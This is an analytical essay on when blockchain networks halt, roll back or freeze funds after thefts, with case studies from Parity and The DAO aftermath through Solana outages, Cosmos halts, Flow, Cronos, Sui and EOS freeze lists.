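Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood's company, Parity Technologies, supplied a wallet program that many users and businesses relied on. The wallets shared code stored in a single separate contract on the chain. In November 2017 somebody took control of that contract and destroyed it. The wallets still held their ether but no longer had the code to spend it.

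In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked at Parity, published *EIP-999*, a formal proposal to put a repaired copy of the code back at the same address. This would have let the owners use their wallets again without taking anything from anyone.

Nick Johnson, an Ethereum developer, supported recovering coins when the cost was low compared with their value, the owner was clear and the coins were definitely stuck. He told cryptonewz (2018) that the Parity case met all three conditions. It was in some ways easier than The DAO, because there was no thief to stop and no deadline.

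Opponents in the proposal's discussion thread mostly objected to the precedent. One compared such proposals to court cases. Another pointed out that whoever can pick winners becomes a target for bribes, and that Parity had a lot to gain. People who had lost smaller sums asked why they had waited longer and been offered nothing. Some thought a rescue would reward carelessness, since Parity did not get a formal outside audit when it changed code that guarded hundreds of millions of dollars. One participant was uneasy that editors had accepted the draft within 40 minutes.

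A rival Ethereum Improvement Proposal, EIP-867, would have created a standard recovery procedure for anyone with lost coins. EIP-867 says that recovery requests are "almost never successful", partly because they are so ad hoc. Schoedon noticed that people rejected the general procedure because they thought rescues should be rare, and then rejected the single rescue because they thought everyone should have the same chance.

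A participant in the thread sorted opinion into four camps, and such a split can block any rescue. Suppose, for example, that 30% of users want no recovery, 25% want only a general procedure, 25% want only a one-off exception, and 20% would accept either. Each proposal then has 45% support and fails, although 70% of users want some kind of rescue. What looks like a commitment to neutrality may therefore partly be disagreement about the method.

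People also disagreed on how to measure opinion. They held a coin vote, as they had in 2016, but Schoedon did not endorse it. Parity then announced that it had "no intention" of splitting the network (Brave New Coin, *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH*), and the coins stayed locked.

The Parity case is the best evidence for the neutralist view on Ethereum, because the remedy was workable and its supporters were well connected. It is also evidence against the idea that a large enough loss always brings a rescue, although the loss arguably threatened Parity's customers and not the network. Self-interest may also have played a part. Many voters in 2016 had money in The DAO, whereas most ether holders in 2018 had nothing in a Parity wallet and stood to gain very slightly from ether's scarcity if the coins stayed locked.

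### Binance: an idea dropped overnight

On 7 May 2019, thieves took about 7,074 bitcoins, worth about $40 million, from the exchange Binance. CryptoGlobe's *Binance has decided not to pursue the re-org approach* (2019) dates the theft to 17:15 UTC. By 06:29 the next morning, Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, had considered asking miners to reverse the theft and decided against it.

Under the plan people suggested to Zhao, Binance would have offered the stolen coins to miners as a reward for undoing the theft. It would have signed new payments of those coins to miners, valid only on a chain where the theft had never happened. To collect them, miners would have had to go back to the block before the theft and build a competing chain from there. If they had succeeded, the thieves would have lost the coins to the miners, and Binance would still not have recovered its money.

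Miners would have profited from replacing the blocks mined since the theft if the price of a bitcoin had held. About 79 blocks would normally have followed the theft by the time Zhao decided, and each earned its miner 12.5 new coins. Replacing them would have cost the original miners around 1,000 coins in rewards, while Binance could have offered about seven times as many. But a price fall of 0.04% would have cost holders as much as the thieves had taken, based on the investor Michael Novogratz's valuation of all bitcoins at $100 billion.

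Zhao listed "revenge" and deterring later thieves among the advantages of a re-org, and damage to Bitcoin's credibility among the disadvantages, according to FXStreet's *Binance decides not to pursue the re-org approach* (2019). cryptonewz (2019) reported that Novogratz called talk of a re-org "close to heresy". It also reported that Adam Back, the head of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, told his followers that the re-org was not happening and listed earlier thefts of $473 million and $72 million that nobody had reversed. Precedent can also support refusing, as it did in Back's argument, because each victim who went without help makes it harder to justify helping the next.

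The episode is weaker evidence than Parity's, since nobody put the plan to miners and it is unclear how many would have agreed.

### Bybit: why later payments get in the way

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said he wasn't sure one man could decide on a rollback and that perhaps the community should vote, according to DL News. Sherwood News' *Massive Bybit hack spurs cold wallet worries and ethereum rollback debate* reported that Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's core developers, called the idea "technically intractable".

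Part of the difficulty in the Bybit case was that Ethereum had worked correctly. The thieves had tricked the people who approved Bybit's transfers into signing the payment, so its signatures were valid and nodes accepted it like any other. In 2010 Bitcoin's developers could point to a broken rule, and The DAO's investors could later point to a faulty program, but Ethereum's developers had no fault in their own software to repair.

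According to CoinGape, Beiko noted another difficulty, which was that the thieves had already started moving the ether. To see why that matters, suppose ether trades at $2,000 and a thief takes 100 ether from an exchange.

1. The thief sells the 100 ether to Ana for $200,000 in dollar tokens.
2. Ana deposits the ether in a lending program as security and borrows $120,000 in tokens, which Ben had put there to earn interest.
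3. Ana pays the $120,000 to Carla for a machine, and Carla delivers it.

The network could take the 100 ether out of the lending program and return it to the exchange, but the thief would still have the $200,000 and Ana's loan would have no collateral. If Ana then stopped repaying the loan, Ben would lose $120,000. Ana would lose the other $80,000, because she had paid $200,000 for the ether and would be left with only a machine worth $120,000. The exchange's entire loss would move to two people who had done nothing wrong.

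The network could also undo all the payments. The thief would lose everything, and the exchange, Ana and Ben would get their money back. But Carla would lose both the machine and the payment for it, unless Ana chose to pay again. The same would happen to everyone else who had sold something for tokens since the theft, including people with no connection to it.

In 2016 The DAO's waiting period kept the attacker from spending the stolen ether, so developers could edit the balances without affecting anyone else's trades. Buterin made the same distinction during the Binance affair, in a tweet quoted in BloombergQuint's *Binance CEO Spurs Outcry by Suggesting Blockchain Rollback*. He said Ethereum's developers had never considered undoing a day of everyone's transactions, and that the damage would have been "possibly fatal".

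Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* treats the refusal to roll back Ethereum as proof of credible neutrality, and lists similar refusals after the $620 million theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022 and the Multichain theft of 2023. That seems too generous, since people deserve little credit for declining a remedy that would have hurt more bystanders than thieves. The article also limits its own defence of neutrality by granting that an existential crisis, such as Bitcoin's in 2010, might still justify a rollback.

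### Bitcoin's argument over confiscation

Bitcoin's users have argued since 2025 about two rule changes that name no one. Both drew complaints about confiscation all the same.

One of them, BIP-110, was a temporary soft fork to limit the images and other data that people store in Bitcoin transactions. Critics noticed that an early draft would have made some existing coins temporarily unspendable, so the author exempted all coins created before the rules took effect. Supporters then set a date after which their nodes would reject any block that did not signal support.

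Di Salvo reported in *BIP-110 Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Bitcoin Miners Refuse to Follow* that when the date arrived on 8 August 2026, only 51 of the previous 2,016 blocks (2.5%) had signalled support, against a threshold of 55%. Without a majority of miners to enforce their soft fork, the supporters split onto their own chain, which stopped after two blocks.

That chain inherited Bitcoin's full mining difficulty, which cannot fall until miners find about 2,000 more blocks. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a large amount of bitcoin, said 99.85% of computing power was on the main chain. If the remaining 0.15% had all mined the other chain, finding those blocks would have taken about 26 years.

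On 9 August, Atack proposed marking the plan as closed (*BIP 110*, 2026). Greg Tonoski, a supporter, objected and asked whether the coins on the stalled chain were now "subject to confiscation". Later that month the chain's only miner announced it would resume, according to Crowdfund Insider's *BIP-110 Revival Push Brings Chain-Split and Replay Risks Back into Focus*. The defeat is weak evidence of how people view confiscation itself, because Saylor and Back had objected less to the goal than to the way supporters tried to force the change through.

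The other proposal, *BIP 361* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026), raises the question far more directly. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out a private key from the matching public key and sign payments as the owner. *BIP 361* estimates that the public keys for more than 34% of all bitcoins are already visible on the chain. About three years after the plan took effect, the network would reject payments to the old kind of address. Two years later, it would stop accepting ordinary signatures from those addresses.

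Lopp and his co-authors argue that someone will lose control of the coins whatever people do. If the rules stay as they are, whoever first builds a powerful enough quantum computer will take the coins, and every other holder will suffer as they reach the market. They would rather nobody could take the coins. A neutralist can reply that taking them with a quantum computer is still theft, whereas rejecting an owner's valid signature breaks the network's own promise.

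The authors seem to have taken that reply seriously. The July 2025 version of *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* warned holders who failed to upgrade that they "will certainly lose access" to their funds. By 2026 the proposal warned of "additional friction" instead. The current draft would let owners recover coins by proving that they know the secret from which their wallet made its keys, which a thief with a quantum computer would be unlikely to know. If this worked for most coins, the authors write, the plan would be "at most mildly confiscatory".

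It would not work for Bitcoin's oldest addresses, whose owners have no such extra secret. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026), these include addresses holding about 1.1 million coins linked to Satoshi Nakamoto. For this group, the authors support a separate plan to limit how fast anyone can spend the coins. The plan would let a quantum thief take the coins slowly, an approach the authors criticise elsewhere in the same document.

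BIP-361 was still a draft at its last revision in June 2026. On 3 December, nine Bitcoin developers made quantum-resistant signatures their top priority and promised a draft by the end of January 2027, according to Crypto Briefing's *Bitcoin Core developers prioritize post-quantum signature proposals by January* (2026). New signatures would protect people who move their coins but would not settle what happens to coins that are not moved. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reported that Saylor rejects a freeze.

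Many Bitcoin users in this dispute apply the word "confiscation" even to a general rule that is announced years ahead and involves no accusation against anyone. A proposal to freeze one named party's coins would presumably meet more resistance on principle, though it would threaten far fewer people's coins.

### Who pays when a network refuses

Refusing to interfere also harms people. Parity's customers never got their ether back, and theft can harm people who have never used a blockchain. CriptoNoticias, writing about the Bybit theft, cited a White House official's estimate that cyberattacks and cryptocurrency thefts supplied up to half of North Korea's foreign currency in 2023, money that would help pay for missiles. People within range of those missiles have no say in the users' decision not to interfere, even if that decision treats all users equally.

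Arvicco answered that justice should be left to the courts. That works when the police can find the thief. A judge can order a person to hand over coins and jail anyone who refuses, but moving the coins still requires a signature from their private key. Court orders have little effect on hackers protected by a foreign government, and if the thief were an AI agent with no operator, the court would have nobody to summon.

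Ethereum's users also find it harder than Bitcoin's to defend refusing to intervene on principle, because they set that principle aside in 2016 to reverse the theft from The DAO. Arthur Hayes, a former head of the exchange BitMEX and a large holder of ether, said after the Bybit theft that he would support another rollback because "we already voted no on immutability". He may have been joking, but the complaint is fair, since the 2016 decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that Ethereum never judges its users.

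Events since 2016 do not fully support the neutralists either. They expected one exception to lead to others. New demands did follow, and Hayes cited the 2016 exception when he made his, but Ethereum's users had not granted any of them by the time of the Bybit theft, almost nine years later.

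## The view that only networks run by a few can act: halts on Solana, BNB Chain and Cosmos

Ethereum's users may have refused later rescues because agreement had become too hard to organize, rather than out of principle. By 2018 a software change needed the agreement of more people than in 2016, and perhaps nobody could have brought them together. On this view, two dozen responsive validators will act where thousands of strangers will not, whatever they believe about neutrality.

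Many people who hold this view say that some chains are decentralised in name only. In Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance*, the engineer Zak Cole says that stopping a chain should take a huge amount of coordination between separate validators, and that ideally nobody would know who they are. If somebody can message a group and "essentially shut down a blockchain", Cole doubts that it should be called one.

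### BNB Chain, October 2022

Cole was talking about BNB Smart Chain, which has close links to Binance. The theft began at a bridge, a service that moves coins between chains by locking them on one and issuing matching coins on the other. At about 22:00 UTC on 6 October 2022, a thief used forged proofs to take 2 million BNB, the chain's own coin, according to The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million*. The coins were worth about $566 million. The thief started moving them to other chains, where BNB's validators had no control over them.

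Binance's Changpeng Zhao announced, "We have asked all validators to temporarily suspend BSC" (Fortune, 2022). The next day BNB Chain (2022) apologised for the theft and said that its team had contacted validators "one by one" and that their different time zones had delayed the halt. The team counted 26 active validators and 44 in total. Blockworks reported that 19 of the 26 had joined the halt, and that no more than 21 validate at the same time.

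About $100 million left the chain, so the halt kept more than four fifths of the stolen coins on it. The validators restarted the chain at around 06:40 UTC, less than nine hours after the theft, with software that also blocked the hackers' accounts, according to Cryptonewz's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022). In a statement that day, BNB Chain promised a vote on whether to freeze the stolen coins.

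Cole contrasted this with 2016, when Ethereum's users argued for weeks. The number of operators explains only part of the difference. Ethereum's users had time to argue because The DAO's waiting period held the coins in place, whereas BNB's validators were losing money while they talked. Ethereum is also harder to stop because it is designed to keep adding blocks when its operators disagree. Solana halts in that situation, as Blockworks noted in an article on one of its outages.

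### Solana: hundreds of operators who want the same thing

Solana is a fast, cheap alternative to Ethereum, and hundreds of people and companies run its nodes. It has stopped completely seven times. Helius' *A Complete History of Solana Outages* attributes five of these outages to bugs and two to floods of automated transactions.

| Outage | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | About 6 hours | Bug in how nodes passed blocks to each other |
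| September 2021 | 17 hours | Bots competing in a token sale |
| April–May 2022 | 8 hours | Bots competing for newly issued collectibles |
| June 2022 | 4.5 hours | Some nodes ran certain transactions twice |
| September 2022 | 8.5 hours | Bug in choosing between competing blocks |
| February 2023 | Almost 19 hours | One oversized block swamped the network |
| February 2024 | About 5 hours | Software bug |

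Solana's last outage ran from 09:53 to 14:57 UTC on 6 February 2024, according to the status notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in Solana* (2024). Solana Compass found no later network-wide outage up to August 2026.

In all seven halts, the chain broke down and its operators repaired it together. Nobody decided to stop it, and none of the halts was aimed at anyone. Even in 2021 and 2022, when bots had caused the trouble, the response didn't require finding out who owned them. Developers changed the rules for everybody, limiting how many transactions a node could pass on and letting users pay extra for priority. The company behind the program that issued the collectibles also began charging a small fee for suspicious attempts, and bot owners lost more than 426 coins to it within days.

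The restarts show how so many operators coordinate. A stopped chain cannot record a vote on where to resume, so the operators decide in a public channel on the chat service Discord. They find the last block that enough validators had confirmed, and each operator makes a copy of the ledger as of that block. They then restart their machines from the copy and wait until validators with at least 80% of the stake are back online.

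Solana needs two thirds of the stake to agree on blocks, so restarting with 80% leaves a margin. If 100 equal validators restarted the chain with only 67 online, it would stop again as soon as one of them failed. With 80 online, 13 can fail. Reaching 80% takes time. In December 2020 the operators spent most of the six hours waiting for enough stake to return, but in 2022 they restarted within an hour and a half of agreeing on the copy.

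Fortune (2024) reported that the February 2024 outage raised questions about how decentralised Solana is. Hundreds of operators agreed on each restart within a day, which is some evidence against the view that a network's ability to act depends only on how many operators it has. But nobody had a reason to object, since every operator and user wanted the chain back. A proposal to shut out one user would have opponents, and the restarts do not show how long it would take to persuade or outvote them.

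### Stopping a chain is quicker than changing it

In August 2026 thieves attacked six chains that shared a piece of software called Cosmos EVM. On one of them, MANTRA Chain, the 38 validators had to install a repair and stop the chain, and they were much faster at stopping it.

Cosmos Labs, the company that maintains the software, had released the fix about 20 hours before the first theft. According to The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug behind a $5.7 million* (2026), the release notes mentioned "important" security fixes without describing the flaw. MANTRA's developers later wrote that 20 hours was not enough to assess, build and test such an upgrade and coordinate it across 38 independent validators.

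The thief then took coins worth about $3.6 million, and nobody noticed for nearly four hours. Most came from a burn address, where people send coins to destroy them, and MANTRA's alarms did not cover it because no coins were ever supposed to leave. The chain stopped four hours and seven minutes after the first theft, so the validators must have acted soon after somebody raised the alarm. By then the thief had sent 94.7% of the coins to an exchange. The chain restarted about 30 hours later on repaired software, and nobody tried to reverse the theft.

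Late detection did more damage than the number of validators. Osmosis, an exchange in the Cosmos family of chains, took 74 days to discover that someone had used a bridge it relied on to create 40 fake bitcoin tokens.

The attack also showed how developers coordinate in private. Cosmos Labs' security policy says that early disclosure puts unpatched networks at risk, so the company may distribute critical fixes privately or arrange upgrades before telling the public. It had patched 37 flaws in 13 months without telling chain operators what the patches were for. Developers who can get validators to install unexplained code have influence over them. But secrecy can also slow a response, because operators who don't know a patch is urgent may delay installing it.

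The developers of KiiChain, which the thieves robbed two days after MANTRA, complained that Cosmos Labs should have told everyone to stop at once. They wrote that a patch takes days to install but "a halt takes minutes". Cosmos Labs recommended halting only after the KiiChain theft. It also had no complete list of the more than 115 public chains in the Cosmos family, and had not known about 11 installations of the faulty software. A small chain can be stopped with a few phone calls only if the caller knows that it exists and who runs it.

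Cosmos Labs found a critical flaw in Cosmos Hub, the oldest Cosmos chain. On 30 November 2026 it asked all validators to stop before it published a fix, which was the order KiiChain had wanted. Pingoru's *Figment* (2026) carries a notice from the validator Figment that puts the halt at 23:06 UTC. Cosmos Labs planned to release the new software once validators with 67% of the voting power had stopped, and to restart the chain eight hours later. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) gave the planned restart as 11:00 UTC the next day and reported that nobody had exploited the flaw.

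Since a third of the voting power is enough to stop the chain, the 67% was presumably a precaution. Publishing a repair helps attackers find the flaw, and if only 34 of 100 equal validators had stopped, one of them coming back early would have restarted the vulnerable chain. With 67 stopped, 34 would have had to come back. Cosmos Labs was still waiting for the 67% three hours into the halt.

### Stopping everyone to hold one thief

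Cosmos Hub's validators had already halted the chain in September 2026, that time because of a single attacker. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that the attacker spent $20,199 on voting tokens in Neutron, a neighbouring chain that its developers were winding down. With these tokens, the attacker passed a proposal that gave them control of two applications holding more than $9 million. The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover", but Toon does not report that an AI was involved.

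Neutron's operators paused their chain, which trapped about $5 million. The attacker had already moved some of the money to Cosmos Hub and exchanged it for ATOM, the Hub's coin. Nobody had exploited the Hub itself, but its validators stopped it for just over 24 hours. White writes in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the validators used the pause to move the attacker's ATOM to a wallet controlled by a group of companies that run validators. The attacker got away with about $1.8 million.

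This case is probably the best evidence that a small group can act against one party. The validators stopped a chain, took a named holder's coins without a signature and restarted the chain in about a day. Ethereum's users needed 33 days to do something similar in 2016. White puts the seizure at 1.73 million ATOM, while Toon reports the halt secured 1.2 million, worth about $2.2 million.

Because of the seizure, everyone else on the Hub lost a day's use of the chain. Using Toon's figure and ignoring any deterrent effect, the halt was worth it only if that day cost the other users less than $2.2 million in total. In 2022, BNB's validators halted their chain to hold more than $460 million of stolen coins, but the halt also froze $5.45 billion of other people's money in applications on the chain until the restart.

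Investors seem to take short stoppages calmly. Solana's coin fell by about 3% during the 2024 outage and soon recovered. But the price is weak evidence of how the outage affected people who needed to make a payment that day.

Validators will also halt a small chain over a fault in a single application. *Berachain Validators Halt Network to Address Balancer V2 Exploits* (Miller, 2025) reports that validators suspended Berachain in November 2025 because of flaws linked to Balancer, a trading application, while Berachain's team arranged an emergency hard fork.

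### Why Flow's operators gave up on rewinding

A group that can stop a chain may still struggle to roll it back. On 27 December 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Flow, a chain run by a foundation and a group of validators, to create counterfeit tokens and steal $3.9 million. Clawditor's *Flow* (2026) reports that the operators stopped the chain within six hours, but that the attacker had already moved assets across bridges.

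The foundation planned to restore the ledger to an earlier point, which would have erased the counterfeits along with every legitimate payment made since. Companies that run bridges objected. According to Cryptonewz's *Flow Blockchain Plans Controversial Rollback to Undo $3.9M Hack*, Smirnov of the bridge company deBridge warned that some users would end up with double balances and others would lose money.

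Suppose that during those hours one user moves 100 tokens from Flow to Ethereum. The bridge locks 100 tokens on Flow and pays out 100 on Ethereum. If Flow's operators then rewind the chain to before the transfer, the user has 100 tokens on each chain, and nothing backs the ones on Ethereum. A second user, who moved 100 tokens from Ethereum to Flow during the same hours, loses them on Flow while the originals stay locked on Ethereum. Flow's validators can edit only Flow, so the bridge company would have to find the first user's extra tokens and repay the second user.

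Smirnov urged validators to stop processing transactions until the foundation explained who would cover such losses. Flow's token fell by more than 40% after the exploit and the announcement of the plan, though it is unclear how much each contributed. The plan also set off an argument over who really controls Flow, as *Flow scraps blockchain 'rollback' plan after community backlash over decentralization* reports.

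The foundation dropped the rollback after the bridge companies' objections pushed Flow's operators towards a remedy aimed more narrowly at the attacker. According to Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery*, validators approved an upgrade that kept legitimate transactions, and the recovery plan was to destroy the counterfeit tokens and temporarily restrict accounts linked to the theft.

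Eight months later, the operators of Cronos, a chain associated with the exchange Crypto.com, went ahead with a rewind. On 30 August 2026 an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token, used it as collateral at the lending application Tectonic and borrowed $120.4 million. According to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), the team noticed after about 36 minutes. The validators stopped the chain and then discarded 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour and 54 minutes of everyone's transactions. This reversed about $111.2 million of the borrowing, but the attacker had already moved the remaining $9.19 million to other chains, so the rewind could not recover it.

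Cronos started producing blocks again about 11 hours after the attack began. A week later, its team was still working with exchanges and bridges to correct their records, the kind of trouble Smirnov had predicted for Flow. The team called the rewind "a hard decision" and argued that restarting without it would have left the borrowed assets with the attacker.

Cronos's validators had a far stronger reason to accept that trouble. They could recover 28 times as much as Flow had lost, and they had less than two hours of transactions to undo, compared with up to six on Flow. The limit Flow's operators ran into is therefore financial. Each hour before a halt adds more transfers that outsiders have already acted on, and the operators must either cover the resulting losses or leave them to others.

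White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, points out that Cronos has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them. If so, the rewind took fewer separate decisions than there were validators. Cronos Network (2026) described the halt as a "validator-consensus emergency action", which may make it sound as if many independent parties agreed to it.

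### Bitcoin and Ethereum were small too

BNB Chain's team promised in 2022 to keep adding validators as it moved "towards further decentralization". Its supporters can say that Bitcoin and Ethereum went through the same stage. Bitcoin had one main author when its users discarded several hours of blocks in 2010, and a fairly small circle of developers wrote Ethereum's fork in 2016. BNB's validators intervened in much the same way when their chain was about two years old.

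This is a fair answer to critics who treat halts as proof that a chain was never a real blockchain, but anyone who gives it concedes most of the argument about how many parties run the network.

The number of operators still leaves much unexplained. Bitcoin was tiny in 2010, yet miners kept extending the faulty chain for hours after Nakamoto asked them to stop. MANTRA's 38 validators stopped their chain soon after learning of the theft, while Cronos's smaller group took more than an hour. Flow's operators abandoned their plan because of companies that had no formal veto over it. A better measure might be the number of people who can block a decision or make it harder to carry out, and on a chain with busy bridges many of them are outsiders.

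The cases people hear about are also a biased sample, because a halt makes news, while a small chain whose validators do nothing about a theft usually doesn't. In most of Elem and Talmon's incidents, nobody used an emergency power. Without knowing how many of those happened on chains that a few people could have stopped, it is hard to say how often small groups act when they can.

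## Can action be aimed at one party? Freeze lists and confiscations

In September 2026, Cosmos Hub's validators stopped their whole chain to freeze one attacker's coins, and nobody else could use it for a day. On several other chains, operators have frozen a thief's coins while ordinary payments continued. Whether operators can do this depends largely on where they keep the list of blocked addresses and how many of them have to apply it.

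### Three kinds of freeze list

Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) is the survey that found a freeze function in 16 of 166 chains and the makings of one in another 19, mostly in the Cosmos family. The 16 chains keep their lists in different places:

| Where the list is | How to add an address | Who can read it | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the software's code | Release a new version, which operators install | Anyone | 5, including VeChain and BNB Chain |
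| In each operator's settings file | Each operator edits the file and restarts | Operators and core developers | 10, including Sui, Aptos and EOS |
| In a contract on the chain | An administrator sends a transaction | Anyone | 1, HECO |

Operators can quickly change a freeze list kept in a settings file, but outsiders cannot see who is on it, so someone could be shut out without any announcement. HECO, a chain linked to the exchange Huobi, has the fastest method. Its nodes read the list from the chain, so a new entry takes effect without a restart. HECO also lists senders and receivers separately, which lets the administrator stop an address from receiving funds as well as sending them.

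Bybit's researchers wrote questions for an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, and refined them on Sui's code, which they already knew contained a freeze function. They then had the model search the code of all 166 chains and checked its findings by hand. On Symbol, the model reported a power to freeze anyone, but the feature it had found lets users refuse tokens from particular senders. The researchers at first missed Plume's freezing code because it was in a separate collection of files. They say they caught this error, yet Plume appears in neither the group of 16 nor the group of 19.

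The count is probably too low. The researchers used the model as a filter, so they could easily have missed a chain that it wrongly cleared. They also searched for lists of blocked addresses, but a group that can rewrite a chain's core contracts can freeze or take funds without one. They put Arbitrum among the chains that might freeze funds in future, and five months later its Security Council took a thief's coins without using a list.

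The count also overstates the difference between chains, because any chain's developers could write a freeze list into new software. VeChain and BNB Chain stand out mainly because their developers did so and their operators adopted the software.

Bybit has an interest in the subject because thieves had robbed it earlier that year and two of the five cases it features involve chains linked to rival exchanges, Binance and Huobi. It also examined only chains whose coins it supports. But the code it cites is public, so anyone can check whether a particular list exists.

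### Sui: why a third of the stake can block an address

On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange application on Sui, by exploiting a flaw in its arithmetic. The thief moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators reacted, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The validators then froze the other $162 million by adding the thief's two addresses to their settings files and restarting their machines, while everyone else could keep using the chain.

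Sui's design made this easier than it would have been on a Cosmos chain. Cosmos validators vote on whole blocks, so a minority that rejects one person's payments also holds up everyone else's in the same blocks. At the time of the theft, Sui's validators approved each transaction separately. A payment went through only after validators with more than two thirds of the stake had signed it.

Suppose there are 100 validators with equal stake, and a payment needs 67 signatures. If 34 validators refuse to sign a payment, the other 66 cannot approve it. The freeze therefore works even if most validators never load the list. Other users are unaffected, because all 100 validators can still approve their payments.

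By the same arithmetic, a group with just over a third of the stake can shut out any user indefinitely without a vote, which should worry anyone who values neutrality. Sui's validators froze the coins first and held a vote only on whether to take them.

The Sui Foundation organised that vote at Cetus's request. Validators voted in proportion to their stake, and holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another. To pass, the proposal needed more yes votes than no votes, and the two together had to represent more than half of the stake. Just over a quarter of the stake could therefore have approved it, although validators would still have had to install the upgrade.

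Voting opened on 27 May and ended early, on 29 May, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. Coinlive reported that 1.5% abstained and 7.2% did not take part, so less than half a percent was opposed. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compared the vote to the DAO fork, which had split Ethereum's community. Sui had so little opposition that hardly anyone was left to run a rival chain.

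The Foundation left its own stake out of the count to stay neutral. But it had a financial interest in the outcome, because the recovery plan also relied on a loan from the Foundation to Cetus, and that loan would be safer the more Cetus recovered from the thief.

Sui's developers changed the rule about whose signature counts, rather than editing balances directly as Ethereum's developers had in 2016. The upgrade let a substitute address sign for the thief's two addresses, but only for two transactions, one from each, whose contents the upgrade specified exactly. These transactions sent the coins to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release them. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two keys each.

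This power is much narrower than a general ability to move other people's coins, but validators could extend it by installing another upgrade that names other addresses. Freeze lists seem to have appealed to developers elsewhere. Aptos, which shares Sui's programming language, had no freeze list when the theft happened and added one on 4 July, six weeks later.

### EOS: one careless producer can undo a freeze

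EOS had far fewer operators than Sui, but some transactions still got past its freezes. Its coin holders elected 21 block producers, who took turns adding blocks. An arbitration body, the EOS Core Arbitration Forum (ECAF), heard disputes between users and could order the producers to freeze an account. In June 2018, soon after the chain started, an arbitrator ordered the producers to freeze 27 accounts. At the time, cryptonewz reported that nobody knew whether they would comply.

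Later that year, Attic Lab, a producer that intended to comply, failed to enforce a freeze and published an investigation of its mistake (Attic Lab, 2018). On the morning of 12 October, its staff set up an extra machine and copied the settings file, including the freeze list, from their other machines. ECAF issued two new orders that night. By 06:00 UTC on 13 October, the staff had added the accounts to the existing machines but had forgotten the new one, which was still downloading the chain. The new machine started producing blocks on 17 October and approved a payment of 4,620 EOS from a frozen account that day.

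Attic Lab accepted responsibility but was wary of refunding the victim in full, because this could make producers a target for swindlers. A swindler could, for instance, have their own account frozen, wait for a producer to make a mistake and then demand compensation. Attic Lab also wrote a program that compared a machine's freeze list with the latest one recorded on the chain and kept the machine from starting if the two differed.

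Not all the other producers were as careful. On 22 February 2019, a hacker took over an account holding about 2 million EOS, and its owner had it added to the freeze list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Blacklist Fail Allows Hacker to Steal $7m in Cryptocurrency* reports that all 21 producers had to update the list by hand, but games.eos, which had just joined the 21, did not. The producer EOS42, quoted by Cyware (2019), wrote only that the account "began to be emptied", while Cyware put the theft at 2.09 million coins. The Cryptonomist reported another case, in which someone moved the coins out of a blocked account through hashfineeosio, another new producer, and sold them in 40 batches of 5,000.

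One lapse was enough because each producer applied its own list only to the blocks it produced. The rules for checking other producers' blocks did not include the list, so when games.eos produced a block containing the hacker's payment, the other 20 checked the signature and the balance, found nothing wrong and built on it.

If each of 21 producers has a 2% chance of having an outdated list, the chance that at least one of them does is:

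1 − 0.98^21 ≈ 35%

On Sui, by contrast, validators with more than two thirds of the stake would have to make the same mistake at once. Bybit groups EOS and Sui together because both keep the list in settings files, but a freeze needed every producer on EOS and only a third of the stake on Sui. EOS's 21 producers could not keep an account frozen, while Sui's more than one hundred validators could, which counts against the view that a network can act only if a few people run it.

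The obvious fix is to make the list part of the rules that every node checks. The other 20 producers would then have rejected the block from games.eos, and the hacker's payment with it. But all the nodes must switch to the new list at the same block. If only half of them have added an address, they will disagree about whether a block is valid, and the chain may split. Operators therefore need a software release and an agreed start time, and a thief can use the delay to move the funds.

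HECO's design avoids the delay because every node reads the same list from the same chain. Whoever controls the administrator's key, usually a small group, decides what goes on that list. Anyone who stole the key could freeze the people trying to respond.

### VeChain and Gnosis Chain: freezing through new software

VeChain, a chain aimed at businesses, was the first to write a freeze list into its code, according to Bybit. On 13 December 2019 a thief took 1.1 billion VET, the chain's coin, from the VeChain Foundation's wallet. CoinDesk's *VeChain Foundation Hacked for $6.5M in VET Token Theft* (2019) reported that the coins were worth about $6.5 million and made up slightly more than 1% of all VET.

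The Foundation responded by adding a function that blocked listed addresses from signing transactions. The Informer Post reported that the list grew to 469 addresses, which held about 737 million VET. This was two thirds of the stolen coins, so the thief had probably sold or moved the rest. The Foundation then promised to let all stakeholders vote on whether to destroy the frozen coins, according to CoolWallet (2019).

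The victim in this case was the organisation behind the chain's software. A user who lost $6.5 million to a careless mistake could hardly have expected developers to write a new function for them and operators to install it within days. The freeze may have been justified, but it supports Arvicco's suspicion that help depends on whom the victim knows.

Gnosis Chain, a relative of Ethereum, used new software twice. In early November 2025, thieves took about $116 million from the trading application Balancer across several chains. Berachain's validators halted their chain, but Gnosis Chain's validators approved a soft fork that froze the attacker's coins there without affecting other users. In 2016 Buterin had proposed the same order for Ethereum, freezing the coins first and deciding what to do with them later.

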